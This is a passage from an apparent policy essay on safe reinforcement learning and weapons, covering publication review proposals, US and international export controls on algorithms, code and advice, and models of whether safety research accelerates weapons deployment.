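Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the field should stay open. Machine-learning code and expertise have already spread worldwide, so in their view restrictions would damage civil research without stopping autonomous weapons. They think governments should instead protect trained weapon models and military data, because good data is scarcer than good algorithms.

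That distinction is useful but needs adjusting for safe RL. Software that recognises tanks learns from pictures of tanks, but the missile and aircraft controllers in this field mostly learn in simulators. A realistic simulator needs an accurate model of a real weapon, and that model is the closest equivalent to scarce military data.

### Review before publication

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, made six recommendations in 2021:

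- Researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers.
- They should make it normal to discuss possible consequences.
- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project.
- They should praise researchers who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should include possible consequences in peer review.
- They should set up a separate process for judging risk.

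The NeurIPS ethics review comes near the end of a project, when researchers may have spent years on a paper and already posted it online. For weapons work, the most useful advice is probably to start considering harms early, while researchers can still choose a civil vehicle as the test case.

In a 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that universities consider review boards for projects with possible military uses, like the boards that already review experiments on people and work with dangerous microbes. They also ask universities to disclose military funding, keep civil and military staff and money separate, and let students decide whether to join classified work. They want to protect open research as well as restrain weapons work, because they fear that governments will otherwise impose their own publication limits.

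A board can only review what researchers bring to it. Many large universities have boards that can advise on misuse and export control, but Boulanin and colleagues heard that scholars, especially junior ones, often don't consult them, sometimes even when they have a duty to. Boards that review experiments on people have more influence because American universities risk losing federal money if they ignore the rules. A board for military AI would need similar backing and some independence from the university, since a university that earns money from defence contracts has a reason to approve them.

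Review also takes time, and most safe RL projects involve only low-risk tasks, such as balancing a simulated pendulum. A board that examined every project would soon frustrate researchers and overlook the few projects that matter. A short questionnaire could identify the projects that need review. It might ask whether the project models a real weapon, whether the result will run on a real weapon, and who is funding the work.

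### A theorem, reusable code and a weapon's controller

The proposals lead to different results depending on what researchers want to release. The table applies them to three examples: a general theorem about shields, software that computes shields for many kinds of vehicle, and a trained controller for a particular missile.

| Proposal | General theorem | Reusable code | Missile controller |
|---|---|---|---|
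| Shevlane and Dafoe | Probably publish | Depends on who lacks only the code | Probably withhold |
| Partnership on AI | Publish and discuss possible uses | Review possible uses before release | Review before the project starts, and again for risk |
| University review board | Approve quickly | Check for weapon models and military sponsors | Full review |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Ask peer reviewers about misuse | Consider a version with fewer functions | Omit details, and consult the university |
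| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Leave open | Leave open | Protect the trained model and its data |
| NeurIPS | Accept | Accept, with safeguards if the risk is high | Refuse if lethality is the main goal |

There is little disagreement about publishing theorems. Alshiekh and colleagues published theirs in 2017, but an engineer who wants to apply it to a missile still needs a model of how the missile moves, which the theorem doesn't provide. Keeping the next theorem secret would therefore do little to slow a weapons programme. It would do more harm to civilian engineers, who would lose both the method and the benefit of other mathematicians checking the proof for mistakes.

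The proposals differ most over code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes software that builds a shield for a small grid world with one command. That saves time for anyone who wants a shield, whether for a warehouse robot or a weapon. NeurIPS suggests that users of high-risk models agree to a code of conduct before they get access. This might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign military.

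Researchers could instead publish the general part of the code with a civil example, such as the warehouse cart, and keep back any model of a real weapon. Other researchers could repeat the civil tests, but a weapons team would have to supply the weapon model, the most specialised part, itself. Major missile programmes already have such models, so this would mainly slow smaller or less experienced teams.

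Withholding code may also delay others less than it did when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Boulanin and colleagues report that large language models already let people carry out cyberattacks without writing code. Such models can also help turn a published method into working software, so more groups can now use a paper without its code.

### What secrecy costs

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks became a standard test for verification tools only because researchers shared them. Sharing let outsiders check proofs about the networks and compare new tools on the same problem. Weapons developers can use the improved tools too, so armed forces also benefit from open research.

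Under the NeurIPS code, authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and should release high-risk models only with safeguards. Both are easy to do for a shield on a delivery drone, but they can conflict for a missile controller, because the information that lets a critic reproduce the result may also let a weapons team copy it.

Withholding the missile controller itself has the clearest benefit. A weapons programme with a similar missile could adapt the controller, and an opponent could test manoeuvres against a copy until one defeated it. Civil safety would lose almost nothing, because a delivery drone can't use a controller trained for a missile. However, governments already have strong reasons to keep such controllers secret. Academic publication rules probably matter more for university projects that use a realistic weapon as a test case, since military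 secrecy rules may not cover them.

Withholding information harms outside scrutiny most. Because the results of the X-62A dogfights are classified, outsiders can't judge whether pilots are right to trust the agents. Readers of Gaudet's paper have a smaller version of this problem when they try to check why the standard controller had no adaptive part.

Armed forces could reduce this problem by publishing evidence about a controller without publishing the controller itself. They could report how many tests they ran, under what conditions, how often the controller broke each limit and how often a human took over. Disclosing the funder would also help, and would rarely reveal anything technical. Armed forces would have good reason to withhold details of failures that would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon, but auditors from outside the programme could still examine those details in private,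 under rules like those for a CUI report.

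## Export controls on algorithms, code and expertise

Export law is compulsory, unlike university review boards and conference rules, which bind only the people who accept them. People have gone to prison for breaking it. It also covers much more than shipments of goods. Emailing source code to another country is an export, and under American law so is showing it to a foreign student in the same room.

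The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department, cover most civil and dual-use items and some military ones. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, cover weapons and related items on the US Munitions List. Which rules apply to safe RL work depends on whether it is public, whether it came from fundamental research, whether it is technical data for a weapon, who receives it and how they will use it. Public information is mostly free of control under both sets of rules, but using it to help someone build a missile usually requires government approval.

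### Is it already public?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't cover unclassified technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (text of 17 August 2026) lists posting on an open website, speaking at a conference open to the public and placing a copy in a public library as forms of publication. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or conference organisers if they intend to make it public.

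eCFR's *Published*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists two exceptions that stay under export control after publication: some encryption software, and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The government can therefore keep export controls on code that is already on the internet, but it hasn't done so for control algorithms.

The ITAR have a narrower exclusion for information in the "public domain". The definition, in a February 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, covers information available through bookshops, public libraries and patents, but conferences count only if they are held in the United States. It also covers public release in any form if the responsible government agency has approved it.

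Under the EAR, uploading material is enough to make it public. Under the ITAR, the State Department's position is that an author needs approval before uploading missile data. In 2015 the department proposed spelling this out in the regulations, but it never adopted the text. Free-speech law adds to the uncertainty. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export controls on encryption code were valid.

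### Is it fundamental research?

Most academic work on safe RL is exempt even before publication. The EAR don't cover technology or software that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, provided they haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

Projects often lose the exemption because of publication terms in their contracts. A sponsor can review a draft solely to check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without affecting the exemption. If a sponsor can forbid publication, the results stay outside the exemption until that power ends. The same applies if the government bars foreign students from the project. Merely mentioning export law in a contract doesn't remove the exemption.

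The exemption covers a project's results but not the technology it uses. If a contractor lends a university team the aerodynamic model of a real missile to test a new barrier function, the team may be free to publish the barrier function, but it can't let everyone in the laboratory see the missile model. The University of California warns its staff that they may need a licence even for fundamental research if it involves access to controlled technology.

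The ITAR's fundamental research exclusion applies only to accredited universities and colleges in the United States. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that companies can also do fundamental research under the EAR. It adds that under the ITAR, unpublished results may not count as public until the responsible agency approves their release.

### Is it technical data for a weapon?

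The ITAR control "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines in part as information required to design, develop or produce a listed item. Software directly related to such an item also counts. The definition excludes general principles of science, mathematics and engineering that are commonly taught in universities, so the CMDP and the Lagrangian method can be shared freely.

eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, in the text of 9 July 2026, covers missiles of every range, the guidance and flight control systems "specially designed" for them, and technical data directly related to either. It makes no distinction between learned and conventional controllers. A filter that keeps a particular missile within its structural limits would be part of its flight control system, so calling it a safety feature makes no difference. The list does exempt hobby rockets, but only if they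 have no active controls such as radio or GPS.

Some entries on the list describe a weapon-related item by its safety function. For example, the aircraft section covered flight control systems that let drones in a swarm avoid colliding with each other. This was the case before a revision in 2025 and probably still is.

That revision affected many parts of the list. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *U.S. Munitions List Final Rule* (2025), published on 27 August, added and updated definitions and created a licence exemption. The new list took effect on 15 September, according to the Federal Register (2025). In 2026, a narrower rule in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* notice removed some aircraft fitted with protective equipment from the list, which has little bearing on learned guidance.

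Unpublished code that isn't on the Munitions List usually comes under the EAR. Ordinary software often isn't listed on the Commerce Control List, so it can go to most countries without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

The rules are less clear about how to classify a trained neural network, which is a long list of numbers that nobody wrote as source code. In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed these numbers as controlled technology for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than any flight controller needs. In May 2025 it said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, though the text was still in the regulations in August 2026. Even so, the rule suggests that Commerce sees a trained network as technology, in which case showing one to a foreign colleague could be an export.

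### Who receives it?

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. Object code, the form of a program that computers run but people can't easily read, is exempt from this rule.

The two sets of regulations identify a person's country differently. Suppose an Iranian student has become a Canadian citizen. The Commerce Department counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so showing the student source code is an export to Canada. The State Department counts every citizenship the student holds or has held, so showing the student missile data is also an export to Iran, for which a licence is very unlikely. If the student becomes a permanent resident of the United States, neither department treats the student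 as a foreign person.

On 30 December 2025 the State Department finalised an ITAR exemption that eases defence trade between the United States, Australia and Britain, according to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026). The exemption has conditions, so an engineer still has to check both the recipient and the technology.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted organisations to companies at least half owned by them. It then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, so anyone dealing with such a company should check whether the restriction has returned.

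### What will they use it for?

An item that is not on any control list can still need a licence because of how it will be used. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* (text of 12 August 2026) applies when an exporter knows that an item will be used in certain countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, to help develop, build, operate or repair a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 km.

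The rule covers civilian vehicles as well as weapons. Suppose an American company sends unpublished shielding software to a Chinese maker of delivery drones. The company needs a licence if it knows that the software is for a drone with a range of 400 km, or if it can't find out the drone's range. No general exceptions apply, and officials must refuse the licence if they decide the export would make a "material contribution" to the spread of these vehicles. The rule covers only items under the EAR, so it doesn't apply to published software.

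A separate rule, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (text of 13 August 2026), bars Americans from supporting missile work in or by the same countries, or Cuba, without a licence. Support includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist the work. The rule follows from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains, directs the president to control Americans' activities connected with missiles.

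That rule excludes published information and fundamental research from a set of restrictions on computer chips, but it has no equivalent exclusion for missiles. An American who takes a job with a Chinese missile programme therefore can't avoid the rule by using only published papers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed widening these limits to cover support for foreign military users and military production. The August 2026 text doesn't include that change.

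### Three cases

The table applies the American rules to a published algorithm, to code based on it and to advice about using it.

| Case | Probable answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A published constrained RL algorithm | No licence | Unpublished additions, or personal help to a weapons programme |
| Its code, unpublished and fitted to a missile simulation | A licence before any foreign person sees it, if the simulation models a real missile | Where the missile data came from, and whether the fundamental research exemption applies |
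| Paid advice to a foreign missile programme | Government approval, even if all the information is public | The country, and whether the advice is general teaching or help with a weapon |

Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues, is outside the EAR because it is published, and it isn't technical data under the ITAR because it describes a general mathematical method. Anyone may therefore download it, teach it or send it to a university in Beijing. The rule on Americans' activities covers sending items that aren't subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another for missile work, but its text leaves unclear whether this includes an American abroad forwarding a published paper to a missile engineer.

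The second case depends mainly on the missile model. If the model contains a contractor's data on a real missile, the code is almost certainly under the ITAR, and the developer needs approval before showing it to a foreign student. If the missile is imaginary and its data comes from a textbook, it is unclear whether the ITAR covers the code. The developer could argue that the code isn't directly related to any weapon. An official could reply that the list covers missiles in general, and that the code might control a real one after modest changes. The developer can ask the State Department for a formal decision.

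University researchers could also rely on the fundamental research exemption. Papers on simulated missiles, such as Gaudet's comparison of interceptor controllers, appear regularly. This suggests that authors often consider such work safe to release, though what other authors do is not a legal defence. The EAR's 300 km rule might apply even if the ITAR don't.

In the third case, an American engineer accepts a fee to help a foreign missile programme train a controller with Constrained Policy Optimization, using only published papers. Under eCFR's *Defense service*, the ITAR control assistance to foreign persons with the design, development, testing or use of a weapon. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* requires approval for such assistance even when it relies only on information in the public domain. The engineer would need approval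 even without the fee, because free help is also assistance.

The State Department might approve the work for an ally, and the exemption for Australia and Britain might cover it. The department's policy is to refuse such requests for China. If the ITAR didn't apply, for instance because the project was a long-range civil drone, the EAR rule on Americans' activities might apply instead.

The hardest question is when teaching becomes assistance. A public lecture on constrained RL presumably doesn't count as assistance even if missile engineers attend, but a private session on why their controller keeps failing does. Conversations after the lecture, questions by email and joint projects are harder to classify. Stony Brook University's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* guidance requires a compliance review of any research on behalf of a foreign organisation or person. It is also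 unsettled whether a company provides a service when its AI model answers a foreign missile engineer's questions.

### United States v. Roth

John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, was an expert on plasma, the electrically charged gas found in lightning and neon signs. A local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, had a US Air Force contract to develop plasma devices that would control airflow over the wings of military drones. Roth worked on the project with graduate students, including one from China and one from Iran.

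At first the Chinese student was supposed to work only on unrestricted parts of the project, while an American student handled the controlled data. Both foreign students later gained access to controlled data. In 2006 Roth also took project documents on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned against it. While there, he arranged to receive a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

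In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in July 2009. The company and one of its physicists pleaded guilty in related cases.

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld Roth's convictions in January 2011. It held that the Munitions List covered the project's data because the work was aimed at military drones, even though the project was still at the testing stage. The law punishes only "willful" violations, and Roth argued that this required knowledge that the data was on the list. The court held that a defendant only had to know that the export was unlawful.

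Under the ruling, early research can count as weapons data. A controller that has flown only in simulation could already be subject to export controls if a defence contract funds it and it is intended for a military missile. But Roth's case is weak evidence that ordinary academics are at risk, because his work was under a military contract and a university officer had warned him directly. The case also didn't test whether the government can punish someone for sharing a published algorithm.

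### Rules outside the United States

American rules overlap with international agreements and other countries' laws. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement are political commitments, so their lists bind exporters only after governments put them into national law.

| Rules | What they are | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | An agreement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles, long-range drones and their technology | In September 2025 the US said it would review exports of large military drones more like those of crewed aircraft |
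| Wassenaar Arrangement | An agreement among 42 countries on conventional arms and dual-use technology | Disagreement with Russia continued to block some updates, so members adopted more controls separately |
| EU Regulation 2021/821 | Binding law on dual-use exports from all EU countries | A new control list took effect in November 2025, with some items that Wassenaar members had not all accepted |
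| China's dual-use regulations | Binding national law, in force since December 2024 | In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military |

None of these changes was aimed at RL. The missile regime's strictest rules cover vehicles that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these vehicles and to judge exports of smaller systems and most components case by case. The regime's list also covers guidance equipment, software and technical help. Each government interprets its own commitments under the regime, so the United States could relax its drone policy without asking the other members to change the text.

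Russia belongs to both agreements, and both work by consensus, so Russia can veto new controls meant partly to restrict its own armed forces. China is not a member of either agreement.

The EU regulation treats advice differently than American law does. A European engineer may need permission to give technical assistance with a listed item for a missile that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the regulation exempts passing on public information or basic scientific research. An engineer who explained a published algorithm to a foreign missile programme might not need permission under this regulation, while an American would need it under the ITAR. National laws on military technology and sanctions could still forbid such help.

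EU law also has no full equivalent of the deemed export. A transfer within the EU to a foreign student who lives there generally isn't an export, although the rules on assistance can cover visitors who live elsewhere. China's regulations are closer to the American approach, because they treat it as an export when a Chinese person or organisation provides controlled technology to a foreign one. They also let the government control unlisted items that might help foreign weapons programmes or threaten China's security.

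In October 2025, China announced controls on some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth materials. After talks with the United States, it suspended those rules until 10 November 2026. The United States has long applied some of its own controls to foreign goods made with American technology, so a product built in a third country can fall under both Chinese and American law.

### What export controls can still stop

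Export controls cannot take back an idea once it is public. Yan and colleagues, for example, built their missile evasion method on PPO, which was already public, so the United States had no unlawful export to prevent.

Controlling such algorithms before publication would also be difficult. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) rates how easily one government can tell whether another is using AI for civil or military purposes, and gives algorithms a rating of "very low". The paper is about large general-purpose models, but the point applies at least as well to constrained RL, because an official reading only the algorithm couldn't tell whether it was meant for a delivery drone or a missile.

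Hickey also points to the cost of converting a civil capability to military use. For a learned missile controller, much of that cost comes from building an accurate missile model, collecting flight data and finding engineers who know why training fails. Much of this isn't public, so export controls on it are more likely to slow a programme than controls on the algorithm. The best argument for controlling advice about public information is that an experienced adviser may remember many failed versions of a method that the published paper leaves out.

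Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose 2024 paper argues for open research, also call restrictions on AI hardware futile. They note that Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets using a small computer from the American company Nvidia. They count at least 24 models of loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area before diving onto a target, across 16 countries. These examples show that widely sold parts get past export controls, but not that the controls have no effect. A buyer who has to go through smugglers may pay more and wait longer. A missile's test data is also easier to protect than a computer module that shops sell to hobbyists.

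### Costs for students and collaboration

Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Fundamental Research* warns that once a university accepts restrictions on a project, it may need a formal plan for protecting the technology, export training for everyone involved and security measures to prevent accidental disclosure. In a small robotics group, the researchers may have to do this work themselves.

Export controls affect foreign students more than American students. Foreign students make up well over half of full-time graduate students in American computer science and electrical engineering. If six of a laboratory's ten members are foreign students, accepting a restricted missile model could leave only four people able to work on it. The other six may have to avoid some meetings and shared folders, and may miss out on publications. A student who joins a restricted project may be unable to publish part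 of a thesis.

Uncertainty about the rules can cause further losses. A professor who doesn't know whether a simulated missile counts as technical data may decide not to recruit a student from China or Iran, even if the project is exempt. Such decisions don't appear in records of licence refusals, so the losses are hard to measure. Excluding all non-citizens would also be a mistake, because permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum have the same access as citizens under these rules.

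Broader controls on RL algorithms could also lead to the monitoring of researchers and the loss of international collaboration that Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear, and researchers in other countries could still publish similar work. Controls on real missile data affect far fewer people. Most safe RL groups can avoid them by testing on a civil vehicle. A group that needs a missile model can keep it in a separate project, though Roth's case shows how easily that separation can fail.

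## Does safety research speed up weapons development?

Safety research probably speeds up a weapon's deployment most when fear of failure is the main reason it isn't in service. If armed forces would field the weapon anyway, safer software mainly changes how much harm the weapon does. Little direct evidence shows which case is more common, so the debate relies heavily on formal models and on what companies and governments say about reliability.

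### Four effects that can oppose each other

Safety research can make a system work better, speed up its approval, widen its use and reduce the harm from each use. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. Suppose a delivery drone injures two people in every 10,000 flights, regulators will approve it in five years, and it will then make 100,000 flights a year. The table shows the number of injuries over the next ten years as each effect is added.

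| Effect added | Years in service | Flights a year | Injuries per 10,000 flights | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Less harm per use | 5 | 100,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Wider use | 5 | 300,000 | 1 | 150 |
| Earlier approval | 7 | 300,000 | 1 | 210 |
| Better performance | 7 | 200,000 | 1 | 140 |

Halving the injury rate prevents 50 injuries. If more cities then allow the drones because of the lower rate, and flights triple, the total rises to 150, which is 50 per cent more than with no safety research. Approval two years earlier adds another 60 injuries. In the last row, the drone completes 90 per cent of its deliveries instead of 60 per cent, so it needs a third fewer flights to deliver the same parcels. In general, if harm per use halves, total harm rises whenever use more than doubles.

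A full count would also include the injuries that drones prevent by replacing other transport. When flights triple, the 200,000 extra flights cause 20 injuries a year. If each replaces a van trip, and vans injure two people per 10,000 trips, the extra flights also prevent 40 injuries. Defenders of precise weapons similarly argue that these weapons reduce harm by replacing unguided bombs and shells. The argument holds when precise weapons do replace cruder ones, but not when commanders use them for attacks they would otherwise have ruled out.

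Better performance is harder to count as a benefit when the system is a weapon. Gaudet estimated that one interceptor with a learned controller could do the work of about 2.5 with the standard controller, which might mean fewer launches. But a missile that hits more often also does more of the harm its designers intended. That may save lives if the target is another missile, but it may kill more people if the target is a building.

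### How a safer technology can become more dangerous

People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, this usually reduces the benefit without cancelling it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how competition can strengthen the effect, based on a model by the political scientist Robert Trager with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe.

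In the model, each developer decides how powerful to make its system, and a more powerful system is more likely to cause a disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at a given level of power. Developers can then keep the same system at lower risk, or build a more powerful one and accept more risk. If they fear losing to each other, they may all choose more power until the safety benefit is gone.

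Safety improvements still reduce risk if developers are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they can't respond by building more powerful ones. Small improvements are therefore most useful when developers are already reckless. According to Modeling Cooperation, a safety breakthrough can raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. The model doesn't account for safety research that itself makes more powerful systems possible, such as a filter that lets a missile fly closer to its structural limits.

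*Notes on risk compensation* suggests a possible civilian example. Training chatbots on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may make companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones.

### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, describes conditions under which a safety improvement makes a race more dangerous. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Each state may learn more after each round, and a state that reaches the highest of three knowledge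 levels can use the technology without risk.

Each state's payoff is −1 in a disaster, −e if it loses the race, and 0 if it wins, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that represents enmity. Both states therefore prefer losing to a disaster, but the greater their enmity, the more risk they will take to avoid losing.

The next table applies the model to two states tied at the middle level, using the paper's settings for low enmity (e = 0.3). Each attempt with the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance of failing harmlessly. The powerful version fails harmlessly only 5 per cent of the time. Each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level after each round.

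| Chance of disaster per attempt, powerful version | Version both states use | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Weaker | 9% |
| 20% | Powerful | 21% |
| 15% | Powerful | 16% |
| 8% | Powerful | 8% |

Cutting the powerful version's risk per attempt from 22 to 20 per cent more than doubles the danger of the race, because that version is now worth the risk. Further cuts reduce the danger, but it doesn't return to its earlier level until the risk per attempt falls to about 8 per cent.

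With these settings, the states switch to the powerful version when the risk falls to about 21 per cent. If enmity doubles to 0.6, they switch at about 34 per cent. Two bitter rivals would already be using the powerful version at a risk of 30 per cent, so reducing that risk to 20 per cent would cut the overall danger from 32 to 21 per cent. Safety research is more likely to backfire when enmity between the rivals is low.

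Stafford and colleagues argue that major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis, and that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remain. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful version safer. They also stress that safety research on weapons isn't always harmful.

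In the model, a disaster hurts both rivals, and an extension in which it hurts only the state that causes it gives similar results. But many weapons failures kill civilians in another country. A government that gives those deaths little weight wasn't limiting its use of the weapon to avoid them, so reducing them shouldn't lead it to use the weapon more. By this reasoning, a limit that protects a weapon's own crew is more likely to increase the weapon's use than one that protects people near the target. The exception is a government that does hold back to spare civilians, whether because of conscience, law or public pressure.

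### When safety costs performance

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, assume a more direct conflict between safety and performance. Each state picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of using the technology without disaster if it wins. Its performance k is its research capability minus s. State 1's chance of winning is then

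e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters.

Suppose two states are equally capable and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 per cent, which is hardly worth the extra danger. If m is 10, it rises to 73 per cent, and lowering safety becomes tempting. This is why more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

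A state that learns it is far behind its rivals may stop racing, while one that learns it is close may cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In the 1950s, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Publishing weapons research can therefore affect a race by revealing a country's progress, even if rivals learn nothing useful from the methods.

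*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a related model to study how the price of computing power affects spending on safety.

The assumption that safety reduces performance doesn't always hold for safe RL. In Gaudet's simulations, the learned controller hit its target more often and exceeded the load limit less often. An engineer who can have both has no reason to sacrifice safety for performance, so a model based on that assumption is of little use in judging whether that controller would make a race more dangerous.

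The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI companies, and its result falls between the hopeful and pessimistic ones. When safety work becomes 25 per cent more effective in the model, companies raise the share of resources they put into research from 50 to 61 per cent. Overall risk still falls, but by less than it would if they kept to their old pace.

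All these results depend on settings the researchers chose, and nobody has estimated those settings for a real missile programme. The models help identify what to look for, above all whether anyone is holding back a weapon because it is unsafe.

### Is unreliability what holds weapons back?

Safety research sometimes speeds up weapons development. The developers of the AI agents for the X-62A added structural limits before live flights, so flying depended on some safety work. The Pentagon's rules also require robustness tests before it fields a weapon that uses AI, and a controller that keeps failing those tests should not be fielded.

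In wartime, though, armed forces have often accepted severe risks. Stafford and colleagues note that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the US military was rapidly changing its aircraft. The physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was very unlikely, and the first test went ahead although some of them were still uneasy.

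*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, cites press reports that Israel's armed forces used AI to recommend targets in Gaza despite known errors. One program reportedly estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or for children who had none. If these accounts are right, the armed forces used these systems even though they were unreliable, and better estimates might have reduced the harm.

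Claims about AI-guided munitions are especially hard to check. In 2021 a UN panel on the war in Libya reported that Kargu-2 attack drones, made by the Turkish company STM, had software that let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that one had chosen and killed a person by itself, and STM's chief executive said an operator has to give the order. A manufacturer may want buyers to believe its drone is highly autonomous and regulators to believe it isn't. Neither the panel's report nor the executive's statement explains how engineers trained the drone's software, so the case offers no evidence about safe RL.

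### Other bottlenecks

Most missiles don't need RL to be effective. Proportional navigation has guided them for decades, and Gaudet's standard controller never missed in the easiest test. A weapons programme that already has a good enough controller gains little from a safer way to train a new one.

Sensors may also matter more than controllers, since even Gaudet's learned controller mostly missed when it had a badly distorted view of the target.

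Setting up production can take longer than either development or approval. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delivery drone company needs four years to build a factory. Its engineers spend one of those years developing a landing controller, and once the factory is ready, the regulator takes another year to approve the drone. Halving the development time doesn't make the first delivery any earlier, because the factory still takes four years. Halving the approval time makes it six months earlier. Safety research speeds up the first delivery only if it shortens a step that is delaying it.

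This argument is stronger for conventional interceptors than for uncrewed combat aircraft. An air force can buy more interceptors that use its existing controller, but it must decide whether to trust a machine-learned pilot before sending it into combat.

### Gains from safety methods and gains from RL

If a learned controller makes a weapon better, the improvement may come from RL in general rather than from the safety method. Very few studies compare the same controller with and without a safety method. The table shows what four of the studies described earlier can establish.

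| Study | Result with RL | Effect of the safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, evading interceptors | Escaped in all 100 tests, against 82 and 62 for scripted manoeuvres | Better control of energy use, no extra escapes |
| Bagci and colleagues, strike planning | Highest reward, but 44% of missions broke a limit | Violations fell to 0.5%, and mean reward fell from 0.69 to 0.57 |
| Hamilton and colleagues, spacecraft docking | Learned to dock with one of two algorithms | Filters helped in some set-ups, but training without one was more reliable overall |
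| Gaudet, interceptor flight control | 95% hits, against 70% for the standard controller | Unclear, because the comparison was between learned and standard controllers |

The first row is the clearest comparison because Yan and colleagues also tested ordinary RL, which escaped just as often. In the second row, the safety method made the planner less effective by the paper's measure but probably made it much easier for a commander to accept.

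Safety methods that don't use RL can also improve performance. For example, Autenrieb and colleagues' adjustable safety margin let a hypersonic glide vehicle fly closer to its limit.

These studies provide stronger evidence that safety methods improve control over a system than that they improve its success rate. If safety methods speed up weapons development, they probably do so mainly by making commanders and officials more willing to approve and use the weapons. None of these studies measured this effect. A direct test would compare similar weapons programmes with and without safety methods, and record how long approval took and how widely the armed forces used each weapon.

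### What "reliable" meant in the Anthropic dispute

In a 2026 dispute, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic both wanted reliability but meant different things by it. The department was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The contracts didn't allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department demanded terms that permitted any lawful use.

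Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but that the department hadn't accepted.

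By this account, unreliability was holding back one use of Claude, and safety research would help remove that obstacle. Others would remain, since the company also called for oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Its statement included no test results, so readers can't tell how much more reliable the company thought its models needed to be.

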